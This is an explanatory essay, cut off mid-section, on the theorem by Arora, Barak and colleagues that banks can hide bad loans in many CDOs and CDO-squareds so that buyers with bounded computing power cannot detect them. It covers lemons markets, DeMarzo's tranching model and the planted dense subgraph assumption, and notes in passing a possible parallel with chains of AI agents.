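# Why buyers cannot feasibly detect cherry-picked assets in layered derivatives, and whether the same limit applies to chains of AI agents

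## Pooled debt, bad assets and hard computations: the background

A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a security that pools many debts, such as home mortgages, and pays investors from the pool in a fixed order of priority. Banks sold CDOs in great numbers before the financial crisis of 2007–09. A bank knows more about its loans than a buyer does, and a buyer who fears getting the worst of them will pay little for any of them. Economists had good reason to think that pooling the loans and selling only the safest part of the payments would remove most of that fear.

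Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) proved in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* that pooling can do the reverse. The four authors, three computer scientists and an economist at Princeton University, circulated the result in 2009. A bank that sells many CDOs at once can concentrate bad loans in some of them, and a buyer who sees the full contents of every CDO still cannot feasibly find the concentration, provided that a certain graph problem is as hard as most specialists believe. People who rely on AI agents that pass work to other agents may face a related problem, since they too receive something assembled from parts that they did not choose and may be unable to check.

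### How a senior tranche protects its buyer

In a simple example, a bank holds 100 mortgages. Each pays $1 million, or nothing if the borrower defaults, which happens with probability 10%. The pool therefore pays $90 million on average. The bank divides the payments into two slices, called tranches. The senior tranche has first claim on the money, up to $80 million. The junior tranche gets whatever remains, so it takes the first losses. The example comes from the Princeton group's 2011 article of the same title in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*.

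The senior buyer loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is below one in a thousand. Now suppose the bank knows whether the default rate is 10% or 15%, but the buyer doesn't. A binomial calculation gives the following average payoffs.

| Default rate | Whole pool | Senior tranche | Junior tranche | Chance that the senior tranche pays in full |
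|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $90 million | $80.0 million | $10.0 million | 99.9% |
| 15% | $85 million | $79.85 million | $5.15 million | 93% |

The bank's private knowledge is worth $5 million on the whole pool, but only about $0.15 million of that falls on the senior tranche, so a buyer of that tranche has little reason to care what the bank knows. (The magazine article also gives a 99.9% chance of full payment at the 15% rate, but that is the figure for 10%. The error doesn't undermine the argument, because shortfalls at 15% average only a little over $2 million when they happen.)

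The weak point is the assumption that loans default independently. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) illustrates this with two bonds, each with a 10% chance of default. A senior claim that fails only when both bonds fail has a 1% chance of default if the bonds are independent, but if they always default together, the chance is 10% and the senior claim is no safer than either bond. American mortgages were closer to the second case than the rating models had assumed. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the report by the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), describes borrowers defaulting in large numbers across many regions at once, when good loans in one region were supposed to offset losses in another.

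Misjudging correlation, which leaves a buyer with the wrong model, is a different problem from the one Arora and colleagues at Princeton described. Their buyers have the right model, with every probability correct, but still cannot price the derivatives they are offered.

Resecuritization means pooling securities that are themselves slices, or tranches, of earlier pools. Under Federal Reserve rules, a pool of two or more assets qualifies if at least one of them is such a tranche. A CDO whose assets are tranches of other CDOs is called a CDO-squared. The second layer widens the gap between what an ideal buyer can check and what a real buyer can check.

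### Lemons, and how an honest seller can signal

Pooling was meant to cure buyers' fear of lemons, which is usually illustrated with used cars. Suppose a working used car is worth $1,000, but 20% of used cars are lemons, which look fine and are worth nothing. A buyer who picks at random should pay at most $800. Owners of good cars know their cars are good and will not sell for $800, so good cars leave the market, and buyers who realise this stop buying. Trade resumes only if sellers want cash badly enough. For example, an owner who is moving abroad and values a working car at $800 will still sell. Economists call the $200 difference between that valuation and the car's $1,000 value a wedge, and Arora and colleagues call it the lemon cost. For a portfolio of securities, they measure it as how much the expected payoff falls when the seller places lemons in the way that is worst for the buyer.

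The idea comes from Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which gives a starker example. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does, so every car should be sold. But at a price *p*, only owners of cars with quality below *p* will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2, which is worth three quarters of *p* to a buyer. The same holds at every price, so nobody buys a car. Akerlof also lists institutions that repair such markets, including guarantees, brand names and professional licences.

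The problem appears to arise even among professionals. In *The Pooling and Tranching of Securities*, DeMarzo (1997, published in 2005) cites an auction of mortgage-backed securities in which all the bidders were investment banks or other sophisticated investors. The winning bid was on average more than 17% above the median bid, most likely because the bidders' private valuations differed.

In DeMarzo's model, a seller has *n* assets. Asset *i* pays *X*ᵢ + *Z*ᵢ, where only the seller knows *X*ᵢ and nobody knows *Z*ᵢ, the remaining risk. The seller values a dollar of future payments at only a fraction δ of a dollar today. Pooling alone hurts the seller, because selling a single undivided pool removes a way to show buyers which assets are good. A seller who sells assets one by one can keep a larger share of the good ones, which buyers take as evidence of quality.

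With tranching, pooling beats selling the assets separately if the pool is large enough and the remaining risks are independent. Those risks average out, and the seller can create a debt claim so safe that its value barely depends on the private information. If the remaining risks all move together, pooling does not help at any size.

The size of the senior tranche then signals the pool's default rate to buyers. In the example of the 100 mortgages, suppose the bank values a future dollar at 90 cents. If it sells the whole pool, buyers assume the worst, a 15% default rate, and pay $85 million. If it sells only the $80 million senior tranche and keeps the junior one, they infer a 10% rate.

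- A bank that knows the rate is 15% gets $85 million by selling everything. If it imitates a good bank, it gets $80 million in cash plus a junior tranche that it values at $4.6 million, which is less.
- A bank that knows the rate is 10% gets $80 million plus a junior tranche that it values at $9 million. That beats $85 million comfortably.

In this example, each bank does best by revealing the truth for any valuation of the future dollar between about 50 and 97 cents. The honest bank still bears a cost, because it has to keep a junior tranche it would rather have sold for cash, but it gets a fair price for the part it sells.

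### Many CDOs, drawn as a graph

In DeMarzo's model, the seller puts all the assets into one pool, issues securities against it, and chooses only where to divide senior securities from junior ones. A large bank has far too many loans for one pool, so it creates hundreds or thousands of CDOs and chooses which loans go into each.

*Complex Financial Products*, a commentary printed alongside the magazine article, illustrates the change with cars. A dealer with 100 cars, each with a 20% chance of being a lemon, can sell the right to use up to 80 of them. The commentary prices this right at about $80,000 (the exact expected value is nearer $78,400), and the dealer has little room to cheat. A dealer who sells a million cars in lots of 100 has much more room to cheat, because he can put the lemons into particular lots.

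Arora and colleagues sort loans into asset classes, groups of similar loans that they assume perform alike. One class might be New Jersey mortgages to borrowers in a certain range of credit scores. Some classes are lemons, and the bank knows which ones, while buyers know only the odds that a class is a lemon. Everything else is public, including the class of every loan in every CDO.

That public information forms a two-sided, or bipartite, graph. The top row has a dot for each CDO, the bottom row has a dot for each asset class, and a line connects a CDO to a class if the CDO contains a loan of that class.

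A small example has four CDOs, A to D, and six classes, 1 to 6. Each class has two loans and each CDO holds three. An even-handed bank might put loans from classes 1, 2 and 3 in A; 1, 4 and 5 in B; 2, 4 and 6 in C; and 3, 5 and 6 in D. Suppose, for simplicity, that classes 1 and 6 are the lemons, and that all their loans default and no others do. Every CDO then holds exactly one bad loan. If each senior tranche can absorb one default but not two, all four pay in full.

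Now suppose the bank uses what it knows. It connects A to 1, 6 and 2; B to 1, 6 and 3; C to 2, 4 and 5; and D to 3, 4 and 5. It has sold the same twelve loans, four of them bad, in CDOs of the same size, but A and B now hold two bad loans each, and their senior tranches fail. A and B are the planted cluster, the set of CDOs in which the seller has concentrated lemons. The Princeton group call it a booby trap. It appears on the drawing as a patch with too many lines, because all four possible lines connect A and B above to 1 and 6 below, where an even spread would give about two.

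The buyer does not know that 1 and 6 are the lemons, so he has to look for any suspiciously dense patch. The rigged drawing also contains a harmless one, where C and D both connect to 4 and 5. Dense patches arise by chance in a graph this small, so they are not evidence of tampering. But a sufficiently dense patch almost never arises by chance in a large random graph, so finding one there would be good evidence of tampering, and finding none would be reassuring.

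The search is hard because the number of possible combinations grows so quickly. There are only 15 ways to choose two suspect classes out of six. If both numbers are ten times larger, there are about four quadrillion ways to choose 20 out of 60.

### What makes a computation infeasible

Computer scientists classify methods by how their running time grows with the size *n* of the input. Time that grows like *n*³ is polynomial, and doubling the size of the input makes the method take eight times as long. Time that grows like 2ⁿ is exponential, and adding a single item to the input doubles the time. For *n* = 100, a machine that performs a billion steps a second finishes *n*³ steps in a thousandth of a second but would need about 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ steps. By convention, polynomial time counts as feasible and exponential time does not. In this literature, a computationally bounded buyer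 is one who can run only polynomial-time computations, which includes every real investor, however rich.

A problem with many possible answers can still be easy if some method avoids checking them all. For some problems, nobody has found such a method so far, and some of these problems are easy to create. Multiplying 7019 by 5683 to get 39,888,977 takes a minute with pencil and paper. Finding the two factors again by trying one prime after another takes several hundred divisions, and every two digits added to the number make this search roughly ten times longer. Better methods exist, but even the best known methods become hopeless as the numbers grow. If someone multiplies two large primes to get a 1,000-digit number, which fits in a paragraph of text, nobody else can work out the factors in any plausible time.

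Arora and colleagues turn this into a deliberately unrealistic derivative. The contract contains a 1,000-digit number and pays out if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to the nearest whole number, is the last digit of one of that number's factors. A seller with modest skills can write the contract and estimate its value well, but even Goldman Sachs would not know what to pay for it. The 2009 proof shows that ordinary-looking CDOs can have the same property. The seller who places the lemons is in the same position as the person who multiplied the factors to produce the number.

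A problem is hard in the worst case if every fast method fails on at least some inputs, which may be rare and contrived. It is hard on average if fast methods fail on typical inputs drawn at random in a specified way. Worst-case hardness is of little use to a dishonest bank, because the portfolios it actually produces must be hard to check. The Princeton proof therefore assumes that the planted dense subgraph problem is hard on average. The problem is to tell a random graph from one in which somebody has hidden an unusually well-connected part.

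This assumption is stronger than the best-known conjecture in the field, that P differs from NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. The conjecture concerns worst cases, so proving it would still leave open whether the bank's portfolios are hard to check. A proof that P *equals* NP would settle the matter in the buyers' favour, at least in theory, because anyone can quickly check a dense patch once somebody has pointed it out. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still listed the question as unsolved on 28 November 2026. On the same day, Basu and Sabin (2026) reported rumours of unpublished breakthroughs in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. *Complex Financial Products* describes the stronger assumption as a drawback of using a realistic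 model. Honest pooling scatters loans at random, so buyers have to examine random graphs, which a theorem about contrived graphs would not cover.

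## The proof that bad assets can be hidden among many CDOs

The model in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* extends the drawing of four CDOs and six asset classes to portfolios of any size. A bank holds *N* asset classes with *C* loans in each. It creates *M* CDOs and puts *D* loans into each, all from different classes. Every loan goes into exactly one CDO, so *MD* = *NC*. A loan from a good class pays in full with probability ½ and otherwise pays nothing, independently of the others. A loan from a lemon class always defaults. The number of lemon classes is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2*n*.

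As in the small example, buyers know these odds and the contents of every pool, but not which classes are lemons. Buyers in real derivatives markets have never had this much information. More information can only help them, so assuming they have it makes the result stronger.

The bank must also put all its loans into the CDOs. It cannot hold back the good ones, so it can profit from its knowledge only by choosing which CDOs the lemons go into. The proof also assumes that the number and size of the CDOs are fixed. This assumption matters because a bank that could put everything into one pool would have no choice about where the lemons go, and DeMarzo's favourable result would apply.

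A default rate of one half is far too high for real mortgages, but it keeps the arithmetic simple, and the results need only that good classes pay noticeably more on average than lemon classes. Instead of classes, the 2009 version used single assets that each appear in several CDOs. Zuckerman (2010), in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, notes that mortgages do not usually appear in several CDOs, but credit default swaps, contracts that insure against a default, often do. Using classes makes the model fit mortgages as well.

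### Lemon cost and the cost of complexity

Let *F* be the total amount that a portfolio of CDOs pays its buyers. It depends on which loans default. The lemon cost is

Δ(*F*) = E[*F* | no lemons] − min over *S* of E[*F* | the classes in *S* are lemons],

where E is the average over chance defaults and *S* runs through every set of 2*n* classes. The minimum stands for the placement that is worst for buyers. Whatever the loans pay and the buyers do not receive stays with the bank.

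If a class's full payoff is 1, a good class is worth ½ on average. Selling the loans individually has a lemon cost of *n*, because 2*n* classes that would have paid ½ each pay nothing. Pooling reduces the lemons problem only if it brings the lemon cost below *n*.

Zuckerman splits the lemon cost into two parts: an unavoidable part, which buyers bear even if an honest seller places the lemons at random, and the cost of dishonest placement. The definition of the cost of complexity isolates the dishonest placement that buyers cannot detect. Let *R* be the honest way of forming pools, which scatters loans at random, and let *P* be some rigged way. *P* and *R* are ε-indistinguishable if every polynomial-time method of estimating a portfolio's expected payoff gives average answers for the two that differ by less than ε. Then

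CoC = max over all such *P* of (average Δ(*F*) for portfolios from *P*) − (average Δ(*F*) for portfolios from *R*).

This is the largest extra loss that a seller can inflict on computationally bounded buyers. The payoff without lemons appears in both terms and cancels, leaving the difference in what buyers receive when 2*n* lemon classes are present.

### How a few lemons sink a large pool

The proof begins with a simplified security called a binary CDO. It pays a fixed sum if at most (*D* + *b*)/2 of its loans default, and nothing otherwise. The number *b* sets the safety margin.

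Suppose a CDO holds *D* = 400 good loans, each with a one-half chance of default. On average 200 default, and the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation, is √*D*/2, or 10. If the CDO fails only when more than 230 loans default, its margin is three standard deviations and it fails about once in 900 times. The bank then replaces some good loans with lemons. Each replacement adds half a default on average, because a lemon always defaults and a good loan defaults half the time. With 60 lemons the average reaches 230, and the CDO fails about half the time. With 120 lemons it fails almost always.

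So if 15% of the loans are lemons, a very safe security becomes about as likely to default as not. In a pool of 10,000 loans with the same margin, 300 lemons, or 3%, would have the same effect. Chance variation grows like √*D*, more slowly than the pool, so larger pools need a smaller share of lemons. The magazine version compares this to an election in which *n* people vote at random. About √*n* voters who all vote the same way have a significant chance of swinging the result.

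The bank has a limited supply of lemons and has to decide how to distribute them. A few lemons hardly affect a CDO's chance of failure. Near the threshold, each extra lemon raises it sharply, and once failure is likely, further lemons add little. The bank therefore does best to choose some number *m* of CDOs, load each with *d* lemons, where *d* is a small multiple of √*D*, and put as few as possible in the rest. (The paper describes the curve as concave below the threshold and convex above it. It is the other way round, and the conclusion depends on that correct shape.)

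A larger example shows how much buyers can lose. Take 5,000 classes of 100 loans, with each loan paying $1 or nothing, and 1,250 CDOs of 400 loans. Suppose that 100 classes are lemons. A binary CDO pays $170 if at most 230 of its loans default, and nothing otherwise. A tranched CDO, the more common kind, pays its senior buyers the same $170, but each default beyond 230 costs them only $1. An honest bank spreads the lemon loans at random, about eight per CDO. A dishonest bank puts 75 into each of 133 CDOs. A normal approximation gives these average losses to buyers, compared with a portfolio without lemons.

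| What the bank sells | Lemons spread at random | Lemons concentrated in 133 CDOs |
|---|---|---|
| Single loans | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Binary CDOs | about $600 | about $17,600 |
| Tranched CDOs | about $14 | about $1,130 |

Honest pooling works very well here, but rigged binary CDOs cost buyers over three times as much as the lemons themselves. This is possible because a binary CDO pays nothing once defaults cross its threshold, even though about 160 of its loans may still be paying, and the bank keeps that money.

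### What an unbounded buyer can rule out

A buyer with a computer would catch the bank in this example by quickly comparing every pair of CDOs. Two honest CDOs share about 32 classes, while two rigged ones share about 78. To avoid detection, the bank needs a bigger portfolio and a thinner cluster, so that no pair of CDOs shares unusually many classes. It can put only some of its lemon loans into the cluster and scatter the rest.

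A buyer with unlimited computing power can still find any cluster that matters. He doesn't know which classes are lemons, but he can check every set of 2*n* classes to see whether some group of *m* CDOs contains too many loans from it. In the example, that means trying about 3 × 10²¹¹ sets of 100 classes. If no set is over-represented, the portfolio is sound no matter which classes are lemons.

This inspection is useful only if honest portfolios pass it, and by Theorem 2 they almost always do. An honest portfolio has on average *mnD*/*N* links between any *n* classes and any *m* CDOs. A planted cluster has *md* links, which is *dN*/(*Dn*) times as many. The theorem applies when this ratio exceeds some small positive power of *N* + *M* and *md* is much larger than *n*.

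The Chernoff bound, a standard inequality, shows that the chance of so many links between one particular set of classes and one particular set of CDOs is at most (*N* + *M*) to the power −ε*md*, for some fixed positive ε. There are at most (*N* + *M*) to the power *n* + *m* ways to choose the two sets. Multiplying these two bounds gives an upper limit on the chance that any such cluster exists. If *md* is large enough compared with *n* + *m*, this limit is close to zero, so a random portfolio almost certainly contains no such cluster.

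The requirement that *md* be much larger than *n* excludes a trivial case. Every CDO contains loans from some asset classes, so any *m* CDOs have *d* links each to some collection of *md* classes. A cluster no denser than that appears in every portfolio, so finding one is not evidence of cherry-picking.

A buyer with unlimited computing power can therefore refuse any portfolio that contains a cluster. A bank that plants one gains nothing and cannot blame chance, which would almost never produce one.

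### The exact hardness assumption

A bounded buyer cannot try every set of classes, and has to hope for a shortcut. The authors assume that none exists for telling apart two kinds of graph:

- In an honest graph, every CDO gets links to *D* classes chosen at random.
- In a rigged graph, the seller first picks 2*n* classes and *m* CDOs at random. Each of those *m* CDOs gets *d* random links to the chosen classes and *D* − *d* random links to classes in general. The other CDOs get *D* random links each, with a slight adjustment so that the chosen classes do not appear more often overall.

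The assumption concerns what happens as all the sizes grow. It requires that, for some fixed positive number γ:

- *N* becomes negligible compared with *MD*, which means that the number of loans per class keeps growing.
- (*md*²/*n*)² becomes negligible compared with *MD*²/*N*. This keeps the cluster thin enough to escape the known tests.
- *n* is at least of order *N* to the power 0.5 + γ, and *m* at least of order *M* to the power 0.5 + γ, so the cluster is not too small.
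- *d* is at most of order √*D*, apart from logarithmic factors.

The assumption is that, under these conditions, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the two kinds of graph with any fixed advantage ε > 0. The advantage is the difference between how often the algorithm answers "rigged" for rigged graphs and for honest ones.

The 2009 version set requirements only on *N* and (*md*²/*n*)². The authors later added limits on *n*, *m* and *d*, which make the assumption weaker and so safer. They still describe it as almost the strongest form that known algorithms allow, and accept that any better algorithm would reduce the losses they derive from it.

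The 2010 conference version also contains worst-case results. For some portfolios, even approximating the lemon cost is as hard as a classic NP-hard problem. Those results rest on more standard conjectures, but the argument about real sellers still depends on the average-case assumption.

### How much a hidden cluster costs

The size of the hidden loss follows from the limit on (*md*²/*n*)². If *d* is about √*D*, the bank can rig up to about *n*√(*M*/*N*) CDOs. Each rigged binary CDO almost always fails and loses its whole payoff, which is about *N*/(2*M*). Multiplying the number of rigged CDOs by the loss on each gives a total loss of order *n*√(*N*/*M*).

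By Theorem 3, the cost of complexity for binary CDOs is at least of order *n*√(*N*/*M*) under three conditions. The safety margin *b* must be at least 3√*D*, so that honest CDOs rarely fail, and *d* must exceed *b* by at least 3√*D*, so that rigged ones nearly always do. Lemons must also be much rarer in the portfolio as a whole than in the cluster.

A tranched CDO loses less when it crosses its threshold, because its buyers bear only the excess defaults. A rigged CDO has about √*D* excess defaults, and each costs *N*/(*MD*). The loss per CDO is therefore smaller by a factor of about √*D*, and the total is of order *n*√(*N*/(*MD*)) (Theorem 4). Under Theorem 1, which collects all the costs, a seller can impose the costs of tampering whenever buyers cannot distinguish honest graphs from rigged ones.

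| Security | Lemon cost, honest pools | Lemon cost, undetectable tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Single loans | *n* | *n* |
| Binary CDOs | *n* · *N*/(*M*√*D*) | *n*√(*N*/*M*) |
| Tranched CDOs | *n* · *N*/(*MD*) | *n*√(*N*/(*MD*)) |

The formulas omit constant and logarithmic factors, so they show how losses grow and are not estimates for a particular portfolio.

These formulas are easier to read in terms of *C*, the number of loans per class. Since *MD* = *NC*, binary CDOs cost *n*√*D*/*C* when honest and *n*√(*D*/*C*) when tampered with. Honest pooling beats selling loans singly if *C* is larger than √*D*. Tampering makes pooling worse than selling singly if *C* is smaller than *D*, that is, if there are more asset classes than CDOs. With 100 loans per class and 400 per CDO, both conditions hold, and the formulas give 0.2*n* for honest pools and 2*n* for tampered ones.

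For tranched CDOs, the cost is *n*/*C* without tampering and *n*/√*C* with it, or 0.01*n* and 0.1*n* with the same numbers. Even with this tenfold increase, pooling still beats selling the loans individually. This is always true in a single layer, because one default can take at most one loan's worth of money from all the tranches together, whereas a binary threshold can turn a small loss into a large one.

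This part of the proof shows only that binary CDOs can make the lemons problem worse than having no derivatives at all. Most real CDOs are tranched, so the result has less practical force. Arora and colleagues reply that real losses are often more abrupt than a tranche's formula suggests, because once a senior tranche loses anything, rating agencies may downgrade it, its price may collapse and lawsuits may follow. That is plausible, but the model does not include these reactions, so it cannot show how close a real tranche comes to the binary case. A second layer of pooling can also cause large losses.

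### What doubt costs the seller

In DeMarzo's model, buyers draw conclusions from how much the seller keeps. Arora and colleagues adapt that model to many CDOs.

Let *f* be the true expected payoff of what the bank offers, and *f*₀ the lowest payoff that buyers consider possible. The bank values a future dollar at δ dollars today. In DeMarzo's equilibrium, it sells the fraction

*q* = (*f*/*f*₀) to the power −1/(1 − δ)

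and buyers, who can work out *f* from *q*, pay a fair price for that fraction. The bank has to keep the rest, although it would rather have cash. If δ is 0.9, the exponent is −10, so the bank must keep a great deal even when *f* is only slightly above *f*₀. DeMarzo himself calls this extreme sensitivity to the worst case a "concerning feature" of such equilibria.

The paper's example sets δ = 0.9 and *n* = 0.1*N*, and values each good class at $1. A bank with the average number of lemons holds loans worth 0.9*N*, and could sell them all at that price if buyers knew everything. The table gives the bank's loss compared with that ideal, as a percentage of *N*. The fractions sold follow from the formula for *q*.

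| What the bank offers | Worst case *f*₀ | Payoff *f* used | Fraction sold | Bank's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loans themselves, without derivatives | 0.8*N* | 0.9*N* | 31% | 6.23% |
| The senior tranche of one CDO | 0.8*N* | 0.8*N* | 100% | about 1% |
| Many binary CDOs, unbounded buyers | 0.75*N* | 0.76*N* | 88% | 2.34% |
| Many binary CDOs, bounded buyers | 0.6*N* | 0.8*N* | 6% | 8.54% |

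A bank that sold nothing would lose 9%, so with bounded buyers the market has almost ceased to exist.

The difference between 2.34% and 8.54% comes entirely from what buyers can rule out. An unbounded buyer who finds no cluster knows the payoff lies in a narrow range, whichever assets are lemons. A bounded buyer must allow for a hidden cluster, which lowers the worst case and widens the range.

These percentages are illustrations and don't follow from the theorems, because the paper assumes the ranges of 0.75*N* to 0.76*N* and 0.6*N* to 0.8*N*. The percentages also put the bank at the top of each range, although a bank with *n* lemons should be somewhere below the top. If it is halfway up, the losses are about 1.9% and 7.5%. With bounded buyers, derivatives are still worse than no derivatives in this example, but by a smaller margin.

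The example also assumes that all the CDOs have the same structure and that the bank keeps the same fraction of each, which the authors call the symmetry assumption. Without it, a bank might be able to signal honesty to buyers by keeping different fractions of different CDOs. The assumption is reasonable in practice because buyers cannot tell the CDOs apart, but the authors have no proof that treating them all alike is the bank's best strategy.

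The paper supports its symmetry assumption with two cases. In the first, the bank puts all the lemons into a separate portfolio, announces this and gives that portfolio away. The announcement might raise the best payoff buyers can imagine for the rest, but it leaves the worst one unchanged, and the worst one determines the price, so the bank does best to give away nothing. In the second, the bank splits its loans into two equal portfolios and keeps a different fraction of each. By the paper's calculation, it does best to keep the same fraction of both. A cleverer scheme could still exist. It would reduce the bank's loss in the signalling example but would not affect Theorems 1 to 4, which do not use the symmetry assumption.

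### Why a correct default model does not help

Coval and colleagues trace the mispricing of CDOs to small errors in estimated default rates and correlations, which tranching magnifies. Better estimates would fix that problem but would not help buyers in the Princeton model, who already have the information they need to detect the bad assets but cannot feasibly do the computation.

The two problems do share a cause, which is that a security with a threshold is very sensitive to small changes in its inputs. That sensitivity magnifies an analyst's mistakes about correlation. The seller in the proof exploits it deliberately and hides the evidence in how the assets are distributed among the pools.

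The model's simplicity is a weak objection, because pricing cannot be easier in general if it is already hard in a special case. Arora and colleagues also extend their results to a version of the Gaussian copula, the formula that banks and rating agencies commonly used to describe how defaults move together. In that version, loans are correlated only with others in the same class.

A more serious challenge is that real buyers may never have come near this limit. In *The Lemon-Squeezing Problem*, Hardie and MacKenzie (2014) drew on 104 interviews with 90 people in the credit markets, including traders, modellers and rating agency staff. They concluded that the main obstacle was the cost of analysis, even for a buyer who had all the relevant information. The safest tranches paid too little to cover that cost. Deutsche Bank, for example, reported earning €6 million on commitments of €6.3 billion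 to support such investments, a return of 0.1%.

Hardie and MacKenzie also point out that banks lost heavily on top-rated tranches of CDOs they had put together themselves, so any private knowledge they had did not protect them. This counts against hidden placement as the main explanation of the crisis. It doesn't affect the theorem, which concerns what buyers could detect with a realistic amount of computation if a seller did know which classes were lemons.

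### Why honest sellers suffer too

A bank that pools its loans at random would like to prove that it did so. Pointing to a cluster proves that one exists, but computer scientists believe that in general no short proof can show that no cluster exists. This belief is related to the conjecture that NP differs from coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. A car dealer can offer a warranty, but the authors see no direct way for a bank to show that an ordinary portfolio of CDOs is clean.

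Buyers therefore have two choices, according to *Complex Financial Products*. If they trust sellers, dishonest sellers can overcharge them. If they don't, they price every portfolio as though it were rigged, so even an honest bank gets a lower price. In the signalling example, the honest bank would sell only 6% of its CDOs even if it had formed the pools completely fairly.

Reputation might solve the problem, since a bank that expects to sell CDOs for many years has reasons not to cheat. In *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives*, the slides for a 2010 talk, Arora, Barak and colleagues conceded that reputation and other outside mechanisms can solve any lemons problem. They claimed only that without those mechanisms, every equilibrium of the DeMarzo-type game suffers from the lemons problem. They then quoted former Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan,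 who admitted in 2008 that he had been wrong to presume that banks' self-interest would lead them to protect their shareholders.

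## What a second layer of pooling adds

In a single layer, tranching limits the damage a dishonest seller can do. But many securities sold before the crisis had two layers. A CDO-squared pools tranches of other CDOs, called inner CDOs, and divides the pool's payments into new tranches. According to figures from the rating agency Moody's, cited by Coval and colleagues, CDOs backed by other structured securities grew from 2.6% of all securitizations by value in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

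A second round of tranching is attractive because it can turn risky junior tranches into safe securities. In the earlier example of two independent bonds, each with a 10% chance of default, the junior tranche fails if either bond does, so it has a 19% chance of default. Suppose an issuer pools it with the junior tranche of another such pair and sells a senior claim that fails only if both junior tranches fail. That claim has a 3.6% chance of default, which makes it safer than any of the four bonds.

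Whetten and Adelson (2005), in *CDOs-Squared Demystified*, a research note from the investment bank Nomura, trace losses through both layers. In their simplest example, three inner pools contain ten borrowers each, and each pool contributes one tranche to the outer pool. The tranche loses nothing from the first two defaults in its pool, and two more wipe it out. The outer pool has a cushion that absorbs one default's worth of loss before its investors lose anything. The investors therefore lose nothing if four defaults are spread over the three pools, but if all four occur in the same pool, two defaults' worth of loss reaches the outer pool and the investors bear half of it.

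Only the number of defaults matters in an ordinary CDO, but their location also matters in a CDO-squared, and a seller who knows which assets are lemons can control it.

### The lemon cost with two layers

*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* extends the one-layer proof to this structure. In the binary version, the securities in both layers pay either a fixed amount or nothing. If fewer than *T* inner CDOs fail, the outer security pays *N*/4, which is half of what all the loans would pay on average without lemons. The threshold *T* is midway between the average number of inner CDOs that fail when the bank spreads its lemons at random and the average number when it plants a cluster.

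The bank in the earlier example has 1,250 CDOs of 400 loans each, and 100 of its 5,000 asset classes are lemons. If it spreads the lemons at random, about 5 CDOs fail. If it concentrates them in 133 CDOs, about 105 fail. An honest portfolio practically never reaches the midpoint of 55 failures and a rigged one practically always does, so buyers of the rigged CDO-squared lose the entire $125,000 it promises.

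In the tranched version, the outer junior tranche absorbs the first *T* dollars that the inner senior tranches lose, and the outer senior buyers bear the rest. Those inner tranches lose about $18 on average in the honest portfolio and about $1,140 in the rigged one, so *T* is about $580. These averages come from a normal approximation and measure buyers' losses relative to a portfolio without lemons.

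| What the bank sells | Lemons spread at random | Lemons concentrated in 133 CDOs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 binary CDOs | about $600 | about $17,600 |
| One binary CDO-squared | almost nothing | about $125,000 |
| 1,250 tranched CDOs | about $14 | about $1,130 |
| One tranched CDO-squared | almost nothing | about $560 |

As with one layer, a buyer could find a cluster this dense, so the theorems cover less dense clusters in larger portfolios. The parameters are *M* = *N*^0.8, *D* = *N*^0.3, *n* = *N*^0.8, *m* = *N*^0.7 and *d* = 6√*D*.

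By Theorem 5, the lemon cost of the binary CDO-squared is then close to *N*/4 if the bank has tampered with it. Otherwise, the cost is at most about *N*/4 times e to the power −*m*²*N*/(*M*²*D*²), leaving out a constant in the exponent. With these sizes the exponent is −*N*^0.2, so the cost without tampering tends to zero as *N* grows.

The proof compares the gap between the two averages with the chance variation around each. A planted cluster causes about *m* extra failures, so the gap is of order *N*^0.7. Chance variation comes from two sources:

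- Once the lemon classes are fixed, the inner CDOs fail independently, because no loan is in two of them. The number of failures then varies by about √*M*, or *N*^0.4.
- The choice of lemon classes also matters, but changing one class affects only the *MD*/*N* CDOs that contain its loans. McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a total can stray when no single input affects it much, keeps this variation to about *MD*/√*N*, or *N*^0.6.

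Both are much smaller than the gap, so a threshold in the middle separates honest portfolios from rigged ones almost perfectly.

Theorem 6 does the same for tranched CDO-squareds. The honest lemon cost again tends to zero, and the tampered cost is of order *n*√(*N*/(*MD*)). (The printed statement of the theorem gives *n*√(*M*/*N*) instead, which is the number of CDOs in the cluster. The proof and the paper's summary table both give *n*√(*N*/(*MD*)).)

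A single layer of tranched CDOs has the same tampered cost, *n*√(*N*/(*MD*)), so the second layer removes the honest cost without adding to the loss from tampering. In the example it halves that loss, because the outer junior tranche absorbs part of it. Arora and colleagues point out that the tampered cost can be exponentially larger than the honest one, but for tranched securities the ratio grows only because the honest cost shrinks. An ideal buyer gains from the second layer because he can refuse rigged portfolios and then bears almost no lemon cost. A real buyer gets none of that gain, though he may be no worse off than before. The loss itself grows only in the binary version, from order *N*^0.9 to *N*/4.

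Even the binary result depends on a thin outer cushion. In the example, the CDO-squared fails once 55 inner CDOs have failed, but the rest could cover the promised $125,000 even after 514 failures. Buyers could insist on a threshold of 500, which would cost an honest bank nothing but would take a dishonest bank several times as many lemons to reach. Buyers of the tranched version could ask for an outer junior tranche of $1,500, still less than 1% of the pool, instead of $580.

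The theorems show that a seller can rig a thinly protected CDO-squared, but not how well a thicker cushion would work in practice. Whetten and Adelson describe thin tranches as common in real deals. In their main example, the outer cushion and the tranche above it each absorb only one default.

### Small errors in default rates and correlation

A CDO-squared can mislead buyers even when nobody has tampered with it. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years and repaid half its face value if it did. The correlation between defaults was 0.2 within a pool and zero between pools. Each pool's middle tranche, the mezzanine, bore the losses between 6% and 12% of the pool's value. The researchers then combined the 40 mezzanine tranches into a CDO-squared and divided it into tranches at the same two points.

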